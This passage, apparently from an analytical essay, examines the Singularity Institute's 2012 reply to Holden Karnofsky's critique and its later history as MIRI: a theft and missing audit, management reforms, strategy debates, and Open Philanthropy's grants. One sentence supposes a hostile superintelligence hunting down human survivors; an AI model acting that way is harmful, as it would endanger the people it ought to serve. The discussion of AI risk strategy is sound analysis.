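Muehlhauser agreed with the concern about the theft and said two former employees had taken the money. Earlier in 2012, SI had won stipulated judgments (court orders whose terms both sides had agreed to) requiring the two to repay everything. It had so far recovered several thousand dollars, less than a tenth of the loss. SI had since merged its bank accounts so there were fewer to watch, and at least three staff members and a treasurer from outside the staff and board checked them regularly. He did not explain how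 the two had stolen the money or why nobody had noticed sooner. He also dated the theft inconsistently, to 2010 in his May comment and 2009 in his July post.

In the comments, he added that thefts of this size were more common than they looked, because many charities keep quiet about them. He knew of one that had lost more and told nobody. Another SI representative recalled that the board had disclosed the theft despite expecting this to hurt SI, partly out of honesty towards donors and partly because embezzlers often move between charities until somebody prosecutes. A reader replied that SI had made things worse for itself by disclosing only part of the story and leaving outsiders to guess the rest.

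The longest exchange was about auditing. A reader named RobertLumley had described the theft to a friend studying accounting and finance, who asked whether an outside accountant audited SI's statements. When they searched and found no sign of an audit, the friend said he would never give to such an organisation. Muehlhauser confirmed that there was no audit. An outside accountant prepared SI's annual tax return, but the books were not yet in good enough order for an accountant to sign off on them, so SI was interviewing bookkeepers. He believed, but wasn't sure, that most charities of SI's size went without an audit because of the cost. Getting free help from an accounting firm was "somewhere around #27" on his list of urgent tasks. He offered to reserve donations for an audit if donors marked them for one.

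Yudkowsky added that tax authorities expected outside accounting only once donations reached $2 million a year, and that SI had recently passed a tax audit. A follow-up comment corrected both claims. The $2 million threshold was a Californian rule for charities, and the audit, which covered 2010, was still under way. Another reader objected that his girlfriend's family ran a smaller company whose books were in order.

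SI apparently broke no law by going without an audit, which would have been a real expense. But a charity that has just lost a fifth of a year's budget to theft needs an audit more than most. The state of SI's books is more worrying than the missing audit, since more than two years after the theft SI could not yet have passed one. The new account checks would make another theft harder, but donors had only SI's word that they were in place.

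### A broader mission and a higher standard

Karnofsky's reply in the comments was mostly about what kind of organisation SI was meant to be. He distinguished three possible missions:

- SI might be trying to assemble a team to build a Friendly AGI.
- It might be developing a theory of safe goals that another team could put into its own AGI.
- It might be committed to reducing the risks of AGI by whatever means worked, possibly including both of these.

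Karnofsky granted that several of his criticisms were weaker if the Singularity Institute (SI) had the broadest mission. Movement-building, for instance, is not a distraction for an organisation that will try anything useful. But he argued that a broad mission raises the standard SI must meet. If SI worked only on a theory of safe goals, a donor could look up who else was doing so, compare their qualifications, set expectations and check the results. An organisation that aims to reduce AI risk in general, and is currently building a community, gives the donor much less to check, so the donor has to rely on its people being exceptional.

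Muehlhauser's concessions about SI weakened his defence of its work on AI. He had answered the charge that SI was backing one dangerous design by explaining that an "FAI team" would study AI risk as a whole. The broader he made the mission, the more he needed to show that SI was outstanding, and he had just conceded much of the case that it was not.

Karnofsky saw Muehlhauser's list of three successes as the main evidence of quality. Muehlhauser called the Sequences the best tool he knew for creating aspiring rationalists, and said the Harry Potter story was surprisingly good at getting the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists. He credited the Singularity Summit with bringing in people such as the philosopher David Chalmers and Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member. Karnofsky had sampled all three and enjoyed them, but did not find them sufficient evidence. They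 show that SI could attract clever people, but not that it could solve a technical problem or guide those who might. Another reader asked what evidence supported SI's claims of comparative advantage, and three weeks later had still not received an answer, despite sending Muehlhauser a private message.

The two sides also disagreed about which charities to compare SI with. Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for donations. Muehlhauser was addressing people who already thought existential risk supremely important, and for them the only relevant comparison was with other groups working on it. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments and said he would leave comparisons with other kinds of charity to someone else. Karnofsky did not accept that existential risk should outweigh all other concerns. He added that Muehlhauser's argument for putting AI first considered how good it would be to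 solve the problem but left out how likely a donor was to help solve it. He traced the disagreement to deep differences in worldview, connected with the debate over Pascal's Mugging, the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should outweigh ordinary, well-supported ones.

Wei Dai saw a gap in the argument about standards and asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would be good enough for the broadest mission, give examples of what it would have achieved, and estimate how likely one was to appear within five or ten years. Muehlhauser wanted the same answers. Without such a description, SI could not tell what would count as success, and it was odd for Karnofsky to leave this unclear when he had asked SI for clear goals. His general point still holds, because a donor can reasonably say that an organisation falls short without knowing exactly how good it would need to be.

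### What readers made of it

One reader wrote that Muehlhauser's reply made a strong case for further donations and gave $3,000. A second agreed and gave $1,100. Muehlhauser was unsure whether such detailed posts helped. He worried that people donate out of warm feeling, and that each additional statement gives them another thing to disagree with.

Someone reposted the organisational part of Karnofsky's critique for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* (2012). One commenter there thought it merely summed up doubts that LessWrong's readers had long shared. Another, who found Karnofsky very persuasive, disagreed because they had often heard on the site that SI was a good place to donate.

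Muehlhauser had expected more argument in July, and asked whether his post was that convincing. Kaj Sotala, whose work the post cites, had shown it to a group of SI's sceptics and suspected that it was not "meaty" enough to provoke much reaction either way. Muehlhauser was disappointed, since he had quoted Karnofsky directly, answered his central points and added arguments that SI had never published. Among others who offered explanations, one called the post boring, and another compared it to a dry paper and complained of reading at least ten times that more information existed elsewhere. TheOtherDave's summary was that nobody else was better suited to the work, that SI did some good movement-building, and that it was fixing its problems but needed more money.

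In most of his concessions, Muehlhauser, who had been in charge of SI for eight months, admitted a fault and added that SI was working on it. One commenter observed that readers usually take this as a rationalisation, like an unfaithful partner's promise that it will never happen again. The commenter thought SI would do better when it could say, "We haven't had any problems of this kind in 5 years".

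## What reforms did he describe, and did they justify funding the institute?

Muehlhauser's reforms were mostly basic administration that SI had neglected for years. They made SI a safer place to send money, but donors could learn little from them about whether its research would be any good. When Karnofsky began recommending grants to the institute in 2016, he still doubted the research and gave other reasons for the grants.

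### The list of May 2012

In his comment under Karnofsky's critique, Muehlhauser listed 18 ways in which SI had changed since September 2011, when it hired him and Louie Helm, its director of development. These were the main ones:

| Kind | Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Little direct management, no work logs | Muehlhauser monitored every project, met each staff member regularly and read their logs |
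| Planning | No strategic plan, no list of research problems | A plan approved by the board and a long, referenced list of problems |
| Donors and money | A broken donor database or none; accountant's advice ignored | A full database, cost tracking for large projects, a search for a bookkeeper |
| Reporting | Very little news of SI's work | Monthly progress reports and three question-and-answer posts |
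| Research | Very few peer-reviewed publications | More due in 2012 than in all earlier years combined |

Muehlhauser had also moved most of the work to remote collaborators. He had a dozen papers in development this way and expected to put in only 5% to 20% of the hours himself. SI had hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write up timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of rational choice, for a leading philosophy journal.

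Some of the improvement began before Muehlhauser arrived. Amy Willey, whom SI hired in December 2009, had started monthly board meetings in February 2010 and monthly financial reports in December 2010. His list also includes the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), which came out in August 2011, just before the list's starting point. But the announcement, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), gave special credit to Helm and Muehlhauser, so he had a fair claim to the plan.

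Several of the improvements Muehlhauser listed were forecasts. Many of the papers had not yet appeared, the new website was unfinished, and the Singularity Institute (SI) had no bookkeeper. He claimed only that SI was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

### Money or management?

Yudkowsky added that the improvements "would not and could not have happened" without more funding than SI had received in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, replying that the donor database, the plan, the monthly reports and the work logs had cost very little, and that he had written the list of research problems in 16 hours. The website and proper bookkeeping cost more, but less than some things SI had already paid for, such as AGI research by Ben Goertzel and apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. Many of the improvements came straight from a beginner's handbook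 on running nonprofits. When he became director and phoned SI's advisers, most said that nobody from SI had ever asked for their advice.

Yudkowsky answered with a list of things that did cost money: Willey, Muehlhauser, Helm, CFAR, and "trying things until something worked". He later said he had not meant to blame everything on a lack of funds. He said he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. In his account, SI lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors had given it enough to take risks, such as paying Muehlhauser to stay before anyone knew he would become director.

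The two accounts are compatible. Good management cost little once SI had a good manager, but SI had to survive until it found one. A commenter who had watched several charities, including the Wikimedia Foundation, take years to become professional thought SI's history was normal. The same commenter recommended *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies* in a blog post. By the commenter's account, Yudkowsky responded that he had read the book in 2000 while founding SI, so SI had the advice from the start but nobody acted on it.

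Another commenter on Karnofsky's critique noted that the reforms came several years after the money, and asked whether SI lacked resources or competence. This was the right question for a donor in 2012. Reforms that cost little are good evidence about the person who made them, but weak evidence that more money will produce further improvements. Muehlhauser thought SI now did need money to recruit researchers, do research and become more accountable. He added that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because of what he could see inside SI, but that he no longer felt this way.

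### The 2011 plan after a year

On 16 July 2012, six days after his reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser reviewed the strategic plan goal by goal in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The plan had 20 numbered goals, 16 of them about outreach, recruitment and administration. He reported success on most of these. SI had secured lines of credit, cleaned up its donor records and achieved six of nine aims for transparency and efficiency. Volunteers were doing two to five times as much work each month as in the previous few years. He was proudest of the launch of CFAR.

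The four research goals had gone less well. SI had partly clarified which problems were open, and it had added half a dozen research associates and nearly a dozen remote researchers. But it had done little to estimate the level of AI risk, which Muehlhauser attributed to lacking the money to hire another researcher. He had never expected SI to be solving problems in Friendly AI theory by the end of 2012. SI had listed solving such problems first among its three strategies, so it had made the most progress on the work it ranked lowest.

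Muehlhauser judged SI "a bit behind where I hoped we'd be by now", largely because it had put so much into CFAR. Yudkowsky's books on rationality, which were part of the plan to reach future researchers, were on hold. One donor had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge, and supporters were impatient for research. He warned that SI would not finish its reforms unless fundraising improved within three to six months. Around that time, SI had raised $70,000 towards a July target of $150,000, according to *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012).

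SI had at least said in the plan what it would do with more money. If yearly donations rose by $500,000 and stayed there, it would hire two more full-time researchers, run a two-week summer programme for students who excelled in mathematics and computing contests, and offer prizes for solving important problems. Karnofsky could have judged SI against these commitments. They would have made a better argument for donating than the list of reforms, but Muehlhauser did not use them in July. He did promise that Yudkowsky's series on open problems would begin in late August, but in late September a reader was still asking whether it was coming.

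### The case to donors

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser argued for putting AI ahead of other existential risks. He wrote that controlling the dangers of synthetic biology would give a civilisation a few decades before the next danger, whereas a Friendly AI could prevent all the other catastrophes, perhaps for billions of years. He also thought AI would probably come first. People in bunkers might survive a nuclear war or an engineered virus, but a hostile superintelligence could look for the survivors.

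He then had to show that donors should give to SI rather than to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the other main group in the field. He granted that FHI had more prestige and publications, but thought SI was freer to do unusual things that worked. His examples were a scholarly wiki on AI risk written by dozens of part-time researchers, fiction that attracted young mathematicians, and the series on open problems. He quoted FHI's director, Nick Bostrom, who thought the two groups complemented each other and that a donor might favour whichever was about to shut down. Bostrom expected opinions to differ if both were doing well. His view is a good argument for keeping SI open, but it gives no reason to think SI would use the next donation better than FHI.

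Muehlhauser accepted that SI should close if somebody founded a more effective and equally flexible organisation. He thought reform was easier, though, because SI already had donors, staff and hard-won experience working on a cause that sounds like science fiction and takes decades to produce results. He admitted, however, that a new organisation would start without SI's bad reputation.

Karnofsky had proposed that donors who cared about existential risk could instead put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that holds the money while the donor decides which organisations to recommend. He thought the incentive created by withholding the money would, by itself, help SI's mission more than a donation would. Muehlhauser asked which charity would run the fund, and pointed out that in the United States such a charity does not have to follow the donor's wishes, though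 it often does. A donor could settle these practical difficulties with a few phone calls.

Muehlhauser's better answer was that SI was improving quickly and that "starving" it would stop the improvement. This somewhat overstated Karnofsky's advice, since he had written that the case for SI having some funding was stronger than the case for it having as much as it did. But the July fundraising figures show that the worry was real, and withholding funds as an incentive to improve works only if the organisation survives long enough to respond.

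### Tiny probabilities and all other charities

Karnofsky had described as Pascal's Mugging the argument that SI deserved money however small its chance of success. He distrusted the argument because the number of lives at stake would decide the question regardless of the evidence about the charity. If there could be 10^16 future lives, as Bostrom estimated, a donation that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives in expectation, yet nobody can tell a chance that small from zero.

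Muehlhauser replied briefly that a forthcoming post by Steven Kaas would explain some problems with Karnofsky's reasoning. He added that SI's leaders did not rely on tiny probabilities anyway, because they thought the probability of a large impact was not tiny, but he gave no figure. A donor needs to know the chance that a gift to SI would change the outcome, which can be very small even if AI is very likely to transform the world.

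Karnofsky's disagreements in the comments bear on this gap, especially his wish to compare SI with every charity that asks for money. Another reason for that comparison, found in his critique, is that people who imagine what a charity might achieve tend to think of charities they have heard of, which are mostly the effective ones. He would therefore be very wary of an apparently incompetent organisation even if he fully accepted its mission and knew of no other group pursuing it.

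I think Karnofsky was right about the comparison, and Yudkowsky later came close to agreeing. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records a meeting on 16 January 2014 at which Karnofsky complained that people put existential risk first without asking whether others were neglecting it. Yudkowsky replied that this "can't possibly be right" and that, at some level of spending on existential risk, the next donation should go to something like the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. All three men also rejected simply multiplying huge benefits by small probabilities, but they could not find a principled replacement.

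### From SI to MIRI

SI sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University in December 2012 and agreed to change its own name to avoid confusion, as MIRI (2013) explained in January 2013. In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, the institute announced that it now did only research and would focus mostly on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It also described the short-term goals of the 2011 plan as "largely accomplished", a more favorable assessment than Muehlhauser had given in July 2012.

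These changes answered Karnofsky better than the May list had. Before hiring anyone, MIRI would test ways of producing research by running small workshops, at about $5,000 each. The first, in November 2012, had four participants and led to a new probabilistic logic. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define its own truth, and the new system partly avoids this limit by assigning probabilities to statements. When MIRI posted a draft of a recent result, Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, commented on it within hours. MIRI chose mathematics partly because outside mathematicians could judge it without sharing MIRI's views about AI, which is close to the kind of test Karnofsky had asked for.

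In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI planned to cut its public outreach further and leave most of that work to FHI and other groups.

Karnofsky remained unconvinced about MIRI's strategy after 17 months of published replies, reports and plans. He called a meeting for 27 October 2013 and brought Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and now head of Anthropic. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he opened by saying that the three of them often complained about the strategy but he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

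MIRI's summary of the meeting (2014) shows that the dispute over tools had changed little. Karnofsky still expected that people would best solve the hardest problems of Friendly AI later, with help from advanced tools. Yudkowsky still feared that too little time would remain by then, and doubted that anyone could make such tools both very helpful and safe. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a question-answering system was relatively plausible, while Yudkowsky thought it was really hard.

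Karnofsky had become more definite about the cause itself by the January 2014 meeting, where he called existential risks "a great opportunity" and said they had nowhere near enough funding. He still thought MIRI was too confident about the future. "The track record of visualizing where it's all going is really bad," he said, whereas people who simply did good things had a very good record.

### Karnofsky's grants

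Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015, and Nate Soares succeeded him. Muehlhauser then joined GiveWell, where Karnofsky was building the grant-making programme that became Open Philanthropy. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Muehlhauser with turning the institute around and improving its reputation with donors.

In his September 2016 essay *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky wrote that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. He also now put less weight on measurable results and quick feedback when judging an idea, which had been one of his main standards for SI in 2012.

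Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI that year, and three larger ones followed:

| Year | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years |

Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI came with a severe review. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and had technical advisers and outside academics assess them. The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper was a clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That now looks like the most likely outcome, which supports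 their doubt. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not the work was good.

Karnofsky and his colleagues therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year. They gave $500,000 because they were unsure of their assessment, wanted more researchers and approaches in the field, and thought MIRI's work might improve. They also wanted to recognise what the institute had already done. It had been writing in depth about the problem of giving AI the right goals since 2001, when few others were, and had helped start CFAR and inspired other useful researchers.

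Most of those achievements date from before Muehlhauser's reforms or came out of movement-building, which Karnofsky had criticised in 2012 as a distraction from SI's goals. Karnofsky still doubted the technical research that MIRI had turned to in 2013. So the reforms do not explain why Open Philanthropy decided to give, though they may explain why it could give without worrying about how MIRI would handle the money. Its staff asked about MIRI's management and budget, but the risks it listed concerned the research, MIRI's distance from mainstream academia, and its undiplomatic manner, and no longer included theft, bookkeeping or planning.

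Two of the reviewers had earlier ties to MIRI. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's critique and worked with Muehlhauser on the outline of SI's broader argument about AI risk. Daniel Dewey, who spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda, was a former SI research associate. These ties might have made the review gentler, so its harsh conclusions are more credible.

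Open Philanthropy's later grants were larger, although it remained sceptical of the research. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), it attributed the increase largely to an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had since funded other groups in the field. It now thought there was a "nontrivial chance" that the research would be extremely valuable. This is a respectable reason for a grant, though it is much closer to SI's old argument about high stakes than Karnofsky's position was in 2012. Open Philanthropy saw much the same advantages and drawbacks in the 2019 grant, and set the amount by combining the judgments of a committee.

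MIRI (2020) called the fourth grant its largest to date. Together with money still due from 2019, it covered roughly 60% of the budget MIRI expected for 2020 and 2021. About $1.46 million of the grant was to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Open Philanthropy later ended that partnership. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's total support at over $14.7 million by July 2022.

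### The turn to policy

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical work because it no longer expected researchers to solve the problem in time. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) asked how confident MIRI was that a research organisation could make a difference in policy. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

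In 2012, Muehlhauser doubted that anyone could enforce a ban on AI, because the research needed so few computers. The most advanced systems now need enormous data centres, which inspectors could find, so a ban is easier to imagine now. MIRI has also gone back to persuading the public, which it gave up in 2013 to concentrate on mathematics.
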